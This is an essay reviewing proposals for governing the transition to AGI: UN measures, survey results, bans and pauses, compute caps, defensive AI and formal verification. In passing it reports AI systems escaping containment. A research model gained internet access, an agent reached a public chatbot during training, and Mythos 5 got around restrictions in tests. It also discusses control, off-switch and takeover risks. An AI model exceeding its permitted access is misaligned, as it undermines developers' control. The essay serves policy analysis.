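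The authors doubt both claims. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and they think today's systems are already close to being able to change a great deal. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. The authors accept that safety work would be neglected on the silent path, but they think people are often badly placed in practice to do unusual amounts of good there. They suspect the silent path attracts so much attention partly because it is easier to imagine AGI arriving in a familiar world than in one that AI has already transformed. They think the case for concentrating on that path is weaker than its popularity suggests, though they don't think doing so is clearly wrong.

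Developments since the essay was published do not fit neatly into any of the three paths. AI agents have become much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which looks like the beginning of a turbocharged economy. Over much the same period, AI has taken on more of the work of AI research, although Google DeepMind's October report found no significant overall speed-up. This overlap weakens the argument about who should prepare for what. If AI transforms the economy in 2028 and automates its own research in 2029, people will have to prepare for the second change before they have dealt with the first.

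People may be able to influence the order in which AI systems are developed. If better tools for reasoning and negotiation would help governments manage AGI, developers could try to build those tools first, and funders could pay people to adopt them. Vaintrob and her co-authors think this could be especially valuable if it moved the world off the silent path, which they consider unusually dangerous. It would require speeding up the helpful systems more than AGI, but the same general-purpose models may drive both.

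They also want more research into which changes will come first, because they think the answer would affect people's plans at least as much as a better forecast of when AGI will arrive. They may be right, but predicting the order could be just as hard as predicting when AGI will arrive, because it involves guessing what each change requires technically, who will pay for it and how fast people will adopt it. A plan that would help on two of the three paths is safer than one that depends on getting the order right. For example, better ways to check the work of AI agents would be useful whether those agents were running businesses or doing safety research.

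## Rules, limits and pauses

Better ways to check AI's work reduce risk only if developers wait for the results. Governments could require them to wait by law, or developers could agree on limits and pauses among themselves. Some of these measures would take weeks and others many years, and they depend on different parts of Glenn's argument.

### The UN panel's proposals

In May 2025 the UN panel that Glenn chaired asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four measures there, which dw2 reprints:

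- A global observatory would follow research relevant to AGI and warn governments early.
- A certification system would identify secure and trustworthy AGI. Glenn's slides explain that this means verifying that an AGI fits human values, stays under control and does not deceive people.
- A framework convention, meaning a treaty that settles the aims first and leaves details to later protocols, would sort AGI work by risk. Some tiers would need only common standards or licences, while riskier work would take place in joint international facilities. The treaty would also set red lines.
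- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN needs an agency for AGI, perhaps something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| Measure | Who would act | What it needs | Likely time | Premise it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special session | General Assembly | A request from most member states | Weeks after the request | Acting later is harder |
| Observatory | UN scientists and staff | Information that companies now keep private | About a year | People can recognise the transition |
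| Certification | Auditors working to UN standards | Tests that reliably expose a deceptive AI | Unknown, since nobody has such tests | Useful action is possible beforehand |
| Framework convention | National governments | Agreement between the United States and China | About four years once both want it | Acting later is harder |
| Agency study | Experts chosen by the UN | A mandate and a small budget | Under a year | None in particular |

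The shorter times are guesses based on recent UN practice. Glenn's panel needed about five months to write its report. The treaty figure assumes that talks would move as fast as they did for past agreements once the main powers were negotiating seriously.

Certification has the most serious problem, because an auditor can't be confident that AGI is safe if its developers can't. The panel itself wrote that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. An honest certifier would then have to refuse everyone, which amounts to a ban, or certify something less than safety.

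A framework convention works better when governments know little, because they can add protocols as they learn more. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper, calls on governments to adopt such a treaty swiftly. It argues that existing efforts do not seem on track to detect or prevent unacceptably dangerous AI. The risk is that governments sign the general part, which commits them to little, and never agree on the protocols.

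In September 2024, 230 political, business and academic leaders asked for a special session, according to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). The UN panel asked again in May 2025. In March 2026, members of the Club of Rome, which studies long-term global risks, and others repeated the request in the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. Two months later, Glenn still listed the session as something for member states to request. A special session should be easier to get than the treaty that is supposed to follow it, so twenty months of requests are a bad sign for the treaty.

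The 2026 letter also overstates its case. Its signatories wrote that the journal *Nature* had announced early forms of AGI, but *Nature* had only published the comment by Chen and his co-authors.

### How a wider group rated the rules

From 15 November to 31 December 2023, before the UN panel existed, the Millennium Project surveyed a larger group about what the rules should be. It used a real-time Delphi, in which participants can read one another's comments and change their own answers until the deadline.

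The Millennium Project's web page *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 regulations and five governance models. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) shows lower participation. Of the 338 people who signed in, only 229 answered any questions, and between 179 and 190 rated each model.

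| Governance model | Effectiveness high or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and charities that uses narrow AI to help enforce the rules | 51% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing international bodies | 47% | 24% |
| AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
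| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The most popular of the five models barely reached 50% support. Even a random sample of 180 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar scores means very little. A UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns received almost equal support, although they are close to opposite ideas. International supervision of chips attracted the most opposition, and it is the only one of the five that would physically limit who can train a powerful model.

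The survey counted how many people gave each rule 9 or 10 out of 10. The rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening ranked highest, with 75% of people giving it one of those scores. 74% did so for the rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI, and 73% for the rule that it must not let unauthorised people or machines operate or change it.

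The lowest scores went to two measures that the Millennium Project recommended anyway. Only 29% gave top marks to software inside every AGI for continuous auditing, which is close to the centre of Glenn's plan, and only 28% did so for learning from the inspection systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics got top marks from 60%, slightly more than the 57% who gave them to making developers prove safety before they get a licence. One participant pointed out that the laws are a plot device, and that Asimov repeatedly parodied how inadequate and contradictory they are.

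The Millennium Project recruited the participants through its own network, so the scores show what people interested in governing AGI want, not what would work. A participant could give an off-switch ten out of ten without knowing how to build one that a clever AGI couldn't get around. The written comments are more useful than the scores because participants used them to explain what would go wrong.

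### How national licensing would work

Most of the rules in the survey belong to a single scheme, in which countries license AGI and a UN agency certifies their licensing procedures. Put together, the recommendations would work roughly like this:

1. The developer builds in the required features, such as the off-switch and software that pauses the AGI when it does something unexpected.
2. Independent auditors examine the system and its training material, and the developer has to prove that it is safe and fits recognised values.
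3. The national regulator grants a licence under a procedure that the UN agency has certified.
4. After release, the AGI reports to the regulator continuously, inspectors make unannounced visits, and users keep logs from which investigators can reconstruct a decision.
5. Governments and the UN agency cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.

One participant in The Millennium Project's survey compared this to aviation, where each country licenses its own pilots and mechanics and approves aircraft parts, and the UN coordinates the rules. The comparison works for administrative procedures, but other participants doubted that anyone could recognise a safe AGI the way aviation regulators can recognise a safe wing. One thought "safety" too vague to prove and preferred to start by forbidding a few behaviours, such as an AGI copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons.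 Another observed that people cannot even prove one another's values. A third thought it nearly impossible to audit training data that may run to trillions of words and word fragments.

An attacker could trigger the off-switch, and shutting down an AGI that a hospital relied on could kill people. One suggestion was to make it possible to switch off parts of the system separately.

The largest gap is that the questions covered only nonmilitary AGI. One participant asked how a civilian agency could stop armies from spreading the technology, and the scheme provides no way to do this. A government could avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project into its defence ministry.

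Licensing depends on two of the argument's premises: that the regulator can recognise which systems need a licence, and that it knows enough beforehand to write a useful audit. A list of forbidden behaviours makes both requirements easier to meet, because an inspector can test whether a model will help design a virus without deciding whether it is AGI. Such a list could also be ready soon. A national law might take a year or two. Glenn wants the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to have experts write a model law that any country could adopt.

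### What governments have done

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on governing AI. In the UN's record of the debate, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed fair access to AI, national sovereignty and help for poorer countries to build their own abilities. That group contains most UN members, so a special session on AGI would need the support of countries that are at least as worried about being left out of AI as about losing control of it.

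The scientific panel's members took up their posts in February 2026 and published a preliminary report at the start of July, after only about six weeks of writing. At the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, reporters asked several times why the panel had made no recommendations, for instance on whether an international body should test new models before release. Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, replied that recommending policies would politicise its work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa acknowledged the drawback that by the time the evidence about AI is conclusive, it may be too late to act.

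The panel has no working group on AGI, but one group covers misalignment and related security problems. In a remark that Glenn's May slides attribute to him, Bengio complained about the lack of an AGI group and added that resistance to discussing loss of control came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. At the July briefing, however, Ressa named "control is not guaranteed" as one of the report's three headlines, and Bengio described AI that speeds up its own development as a plausible scenario for which societies are unprepared.

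The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the meeting drew thousands of participants and had four themes. The Dialogue is meant to find common ground among governments and cannot bind them.

Any binding rule needs the United States to take part. Ressa said at the United Nations briefing that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, and that China has another 15%. A treaty that every country except the United States obeyed would cover only a quarter of that computing power. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Earlier that month, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November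 2026) quoted him as saying he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

The American government may intervene despite opposition to regulation. An Al Jazeera reporter said at the July briefing that the government had taken away Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and reinstated them only the night before. If so, a government can stop a model far faster than the treaty timetables imply, at least when the developer is within its borders.

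### Bans and pauses

In Bostrom's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, under which governments would enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. They do seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity through the transition.

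The case for a ban depends almost entirely on the premise that the arrival of very powerful AI determines what follows, and that nobody can correct a bad start. If that premise is false, a ban gives up a great deal for little benefit. But a ban requires less foresight than licensing, because a government can forbid a system without knowing how to make it safe. The government still has to know which systems to forbid, and a ban needs at least as much international agreement as a treaty on AGI would.

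Other people have asked for less sweeping limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called in September 2025 for international red lines by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures asked for a ban on superintelligence. In Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, Tegmark objected to companies pursuing it without a regulatory framework, which leaves room for building it once there is one.

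OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the second pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

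These pauses needed no treaty, and the second produced specific improvements. They support Bostrom's view that developers learn most from working with the real system, since nobody would have found this fault by thinking about AGI in 2015. But 11 days is only about a tenth of the first stage of the pause in his model, and containing a model better is a much smaller task than ensuring it would behave well if it escaped.

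Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The company told reporters that no security incident had prompted the delay. A company can do this alone while its rivals are roughly level with it, but the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its earlier promise to pause still applies.

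### OpenAI's proposed limits

Competition is the main reason OpenAI gives for wanting common rules. It says the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November. Developers should accept limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI needs a limit, because people may be unable to control what they can't understand. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control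 of the future.

This is a considerable change from May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever called for an international regulator but argued that stopping superintelligence would require global surveillance and might fail even then, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November, as reported in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

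perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go on. He thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. The leading developers could in principle agree to such a limit within weeks, so it is one of the few international measures that might be ready by then. It would also avoid the argument over what counts as AGI, because people only have to agree on a number.

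In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed out problems with the number. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

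A company that stopped at the agreed perplexity could still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking or AI research, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. It could therefore build what the limit was supposed to prevent without exceeding the limit. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and that figures from different companies are hard to compare. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

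Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were already worse at next-token prediction than fairly small models. By that standard, AI passed human ability years ago, when it was not yet much of a danger. A perplexity limit could still roughly limit the pace of one kind of training, and OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. But those would have to include direct tests of dangerous abilities, which would then provide most of the protection.

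The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Republic World reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. The two ideas fit together fairly well, since a law could give outsiders the access they need to check whether a company has reached a limit.

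### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause at the right moment, but he lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make matters worse. How serious these risks are depends on who pauses.

| Kind of pause | What it requires | How long it can last | Premise it depends on most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company waits | A lead over its rivals | Until a rival catches up, now a few months at most | People can recognise the transition | It ends too soon |
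| One government imposes a moratorium | A law and inspectors | Possibly years | Acting later is harder | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Countries agree on a ban | A treaty that includes the United States and China | Indefinitely | AGI's arrival settles what follows | It becomes permanent, or enforcement becomes oppressive |

One worry about pausing too early is that if nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Unheeded warnings can have the same effect when no disaster follows. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*, its co-president Paul Shrivastava gives the usual reply that by the time a threat is undeniable, there is much less time left to act on it. Both could be right, because a pause can be too early to teach researchers much and still be the last one that governments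 manage to agree on. OpenAI's first pause did not stop it from pausing again a month later, although an actual incident is easier to act on than a forecast.

Work might also continue somewhere else, perhaps in secret or in a less cooperative country. This is a strong objection to a moratorium in one country, but a weaker one to an agreement between the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters. A developer trying to evade that agreement would have few places to do a very large training run. This is true only as long as dangerous systems need such clusters. Bostrom warns that a long pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a superintelligence, which nobody could police.

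Another objection is that pauses can lead to a build-up of unused computing power, often called an overhang. Suppose that a treaty stops large training runs for four years while the computing power available to developers doubles every year. Developers would have 16 times as much when the treaty ended, and AI might advance explosively before society had a chance to get used to weaker systems. After a four-month pause, they would have only about 26% more. This is therefore a strong objection to long pauses that restrict neither chips nor research, but it barely applies to short pauses.

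Yudkowsky and Soares' ban would avoid an overhang because it also covers infrastructure and algorithms. But inspectors would then have to watch chip factories and research groups as well as data centres, which raises another risk on Bostrom's list, that a control system pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Preventing an overhang more thoroughly requires more surveillance, so people who favour a ban have to accept some of each danger or argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the alternative is almost certain death.

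Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water, and can keep putting it off for another minute. Officials who are neither old nor ill might likewise find a reason to wait each time the launch date arrived. Whether this is a danger depends on how risky superintelligence is. If it would almost certainly kill everyone, a permanent pause would lose very little, but if the risk could fall to a few percent, the pause would deny people cures and long lives they could probably have had.

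Some of the other dangers come more from campaigning for a pause than from the pause itself. Calls to stop AI could convince generals that it is worth racing for, lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers, or polarise the issue so much that institutions can no longer make careful policy on it. Even if these calls fail, they might do some good, because governments and companies may fund more safety research as a compromise.

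Bostrom's example of a workable agreement is much more limited than a ban on research. If American and Chinese projects were level and about to build dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would leave little time for an overhang to build up and would need far less surveillance than a ban. But both governments would have to agree that the dangerous point had arrived, while each suspected that the other was behind and wanted time to catch up.

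## Keeping AI narrow and using it for protection

Bans and pauses limit how far AI develops. Some researchers would instead limit what kind of AI companies build, so that even very capable systems stay under control. Others want to use AI to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous systems arrive. People often recommend both approaches, although general-purpose models can do protective work too.

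### Keeping three properties apart

In his March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objects to combining high levels of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well) in one system. He doesn't object to general AI or very capable AI as such. AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A system that matched the best people on all three properties could replace them altogether, and Aguirre thinks nobody could control one that far exceeded them.

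He wants governments to count and cap computation, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. No system could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The cap on total operations was higher than anyone had reached when he wrote. By his rough conversion, the speed limit is about the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

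The chips could help to enforce the caps. One company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of them, on machines that only ASML can supply. Each chip could hold a secret digital key, refuse to connect to chips outside an approved group, and stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. An inspector could also check a chip's location. If the chip answers a request with a signed message within two milliseconds, it must be less than 300 kilometres away, because the messages can't travel faster than light.

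Aguirre would also hold developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the properties or that people can reliably control it.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary liability for carelessness |
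| Self-driving car | Yes | No | At driving | Existing rules for cars |
| Expert adviser that answers questions but can't act | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary liability for carelessness |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict liability, in some cases criminal |

A legislature could clarify liability quickly because it wouldn't first have to write detailed technical standards. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If an AI did ten trillion dollars of damage and its developer was worth one trillion, the developer would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Nobody could enforce liability after an AI takeover, because there would be no court to sue in. Aguirre accepts that liability is not ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He would let judges halt dangerous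 projects, and would add tiered licences, with requirements ranging from simple notification to numerical safety guarantees before development starts.

Companies would then build what he calls Tool AI, which people can control in proportion to its power. He thinks the world would lose surprisingly little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. Medicine also already has millions of able researchers who could do more with better tools. He admits that some cures would take longer, but says almost everyone would still benefit eventually. Many people who are already old or ill would not, and Bostrom's argument for a shorter wait is largely about them.

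### Many services in place of one agent

Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AGI. Six years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that companies would have little reason to build it. He imagined a large collection of AI services, in which one system translates, another designs spacecraft, and others develop and test new AI. Together they could do everything people hope to get from AGI, including improving AI, without any single system that pursues its own goals in the world.

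Translation is his main example. A superb translator might need to know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but it still only turns one text into another, and then the task is over. Engineers could test each service before release, because the product would not rewrite itself. They could also have independently built systems check one another's work, which is harder if one agent does everything.

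Drexler meant this partly as a forecast. He found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Language models are evidence against this forecast, since one model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions. In November 2026 general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot, a task that specialised systems used to do. A company that can adapt an existing model has less reason to build a new one for every task.

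Some of Drexler's picture still applies, because a company can give a general model one job, limited information and no internet connection. But the model is then limited by its permissions rather than its abilities. A translation program that never learned to hack can't hack, whoever gets hold of it, while a general model assigned to translate might if it got around its restrictions, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests.

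Drexler saw no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He warned that services could help people who want to do harm, or could interact so that together they behaved like an agent nobody had designed. He expected somebody to build AGI unless others prevented it, but hoped that by then good services would help people contain it.

### Limits that don't need a sharp line

If general models keep replacing specialised ones, a law that permits only narrow AI looks hopeless. Aguirre's limits are more practical because a regulator can count the computing operations that went into a model, or require a person to approve every payment it makes, without deciding whether the model is narrow or general. Disputes over the definition of AGI would then matter much less.

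A cap on computation goes out of date. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced systems improved at that rate, after three years developers could do within the cap what would have taken nearly 16 times as much computation at the start. To hold abilities steady, the regulator would by then have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to about 6 × 10²⁵, and keep lowering it until it applied to small clusters and eventually to single chips.

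In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar criticism of a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Newer models also do more of their computation while answering questions, which a limit on training alone would miss. Aguirre's cap on speed covers some of that computation.

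Autonomy is hard to limit for a different reason. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing hard on any of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Customers also want autonomy, because one employee can supervise perhaps two agents that ask permission for everything, but might manage fifty that ask only about large decisions. The steep rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that developers are moving quickly towards the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

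These limits are therefore better at delaying AI development than at stopping it permanently, which is roughly what Aguirre claims. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade and wants people to use that time to decide what they are willing to build. Governments also have limited time to adopt the caps, because if they wait for proof of danger, computing may become so cheap that they can no longer track its use.

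### Getting protection in place first

Limits on AI need somebody with the authority to impose them. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, recommends speeding up the applications of AI that reduce risk, which a small group can start doing without anyone's permission. Better forecasting tools could warn leaders of a danger in time to act. AI inspectors might verify a treaty without leaking the secrets they saw, which would remove one obstacle to agreements between rivals. Other tools would target particular threats, for example by screening orders for genetic material to stop anyone from assembling a pandemic virus.

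A small gain in time can matter a lot if it changes which ability arrives first. Suppose AI that can design such a virus is 20 months away, while software that can recognise newly designed viruses is 24 months away. The world would be exposed for four months. If researchers finish the software six months sooner, it will be ready two months before the AI. The same six months would achieve very little if the software were already due five years before the AI.

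This is one of the clearest cases where the timing of work affects its value. People can do only part of the work in advance, because the tools depend on AI good enough to run them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting the examples a future model will need to learn from, writing tests that measure success, and persuading companies to reserve computing power for protective research. Institutions can also prepare to adopt the tools, since a screening program helps only once the laboratories that make genetic material use it.

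Forethought expects the market to supply the most profitable tools anyway, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months. It might bring less profitable ones forward by many months or even years. The authors think around 30% of people who work on existential risk should make this their focus now. That seems high for a field with so little experience of what works, but their reasoning is sound, since this work doesn't have to wait for the US and Chinese governments. They also warn that some of the tools could do harm. Software that helps people coordinate could help a small group take power, and software that makes promises binding could commit humanity to a bad choice.

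Buterin also worries about small cliques, and he builds his approach around that concern. He calls it d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and should prefer those that don't give more power to a central authority. He illustrates this with an imagined outbreak in 2042, when buildings have good air filters, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from published instructions.

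Several modest defences can together stop an epidemic, whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that number, and masks and staying at home cut the remaining infections by 40%, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies away.

The objection Buterin takes most seriously came from AI safety researchers. They said his plan would be fine for the next fifty years, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. He accepts much of this, and would begin with liability and extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security.

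If that were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new permission each week. The permission would cover every such chip or none, so nobody could make exceptions. He thinks a year of urgent work at a critical moment could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into the chips long before anyone used it, so this emergency measure needs as much early preparation as the rules Glenn wants.

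Filters and vaccines also protect against dangers that somebody has already understood. A superintelligence trying to get around them could look for an attack that no defender had thought of. Defensive technology therefore works better against people who misuse AI, and against AI of moderate ability, than against the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Narrow AI as a world police force

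Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, explored a far more centralised form of protection in 2018. He assumed that nobody would find a safe way to build a self-improving superintelligence, and asked how one country could stop everyone else from building one. Goertzel had earlier suggested an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited AGI that would keep the world under control while people worked out what to do next. Turchin thought the nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, so he wanted to use narrow AI instead.

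In his plan, the secret service of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China, uses narrow AI to break codes, analyse surveillance data and plan strategy until it has a decisive lead over every rival. It then takes control of the world and turns the same technology into an "AI police" that finds and stops forbidden AI research. His precedent is the British machine that helped break the German Enigma cipher. The Allies could tell they were ahead because the Germans would have changed their codes if they had known the cipher was broken.

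Turchin presents this as the logical course for a certain kind of state but doesn't recommend it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. One that succeeded might become a permanent dictatorship, and its motive would more likely have been nationalism than concern about AI. These objections seem decisive, since the plan would bring about one of the disasters that managing AGI well is meant to prevent. Buterin has complained more generally about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site.

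The plan is also out of date, because it relied on narrow AI advancing while general AI lagged behind. Turchin thought this gap would leave a small window of opportunity. Today a secret service would probably use a general-purpose model for much of this work, so it would depend on something close to the technology it was trying to forbid.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal software verification, a less dramatic form of protection, has already produced results. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in proving properties of programs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

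Programmers usually look for faults in such libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, which fuzzing can't. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of just 20 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 10³¹ years to get through them.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned each existing fuzzing test into an exact mathematical statement that the library would not fail under certain conditions. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which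 helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it.

The total length given in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) comes to about 750,000 lines for each entry point. Nobody could read that much, but people don't need to read the proofs to trust them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained why proofs suit language models so well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small, carefully verified checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. This avoids the difficulty of checking AI's work that Cotra raised.

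The saving in labour is large, since experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4. But the guarantees apply only to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and so far only to programs that run one thread at a time on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors. A bank's software could also satisfy every property proved about it and still let the wrong person withdraw money, if preventing that was not one of the properties.

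Within those limits, the advantage to defenders should last. Attackers' AI can't find an exception to a true theorem, however good it becomes, so a proof stays valid until somebody changes the program or one of the assumptions fails. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may come to depend on such proofs instead of on racing to repair each new flaw. That is a long way off for most software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the safer place to start. It also recommends other measures that can cover larger programs and deliver results sooner.

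### Project Glasswing

Finding flaws is faster than proving that none exist, but attackers can find them too. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no guidance. Two months later, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software first.

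Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them, while attackers need to exploit them. Keeping Mythos away from attackers may therefore have done more good than giving it to defenders, although a working attack does help defenders decide which repairs are urgent.

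The head start was short. On 9 June, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Such safeguards can extend the defenders' lead only until someone publishes an equally good model for download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) implies that by October the best downloadable models were roughly level with the closed models of March or April, when the programme started.

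Giving defenders early access to a model can still leave software safer after attackers get it too. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If defenders use the model first and repair all 60, attackers gain nothing when they get it. If defenders repair only 54, attackers can find the other six, and one may be enough for an attack. Users also have to install the repairs, and many are slow to do so. A better model might then find 20 of the 40 flaws the first model missed, and defenders would again need to repair them before attackers got that model.

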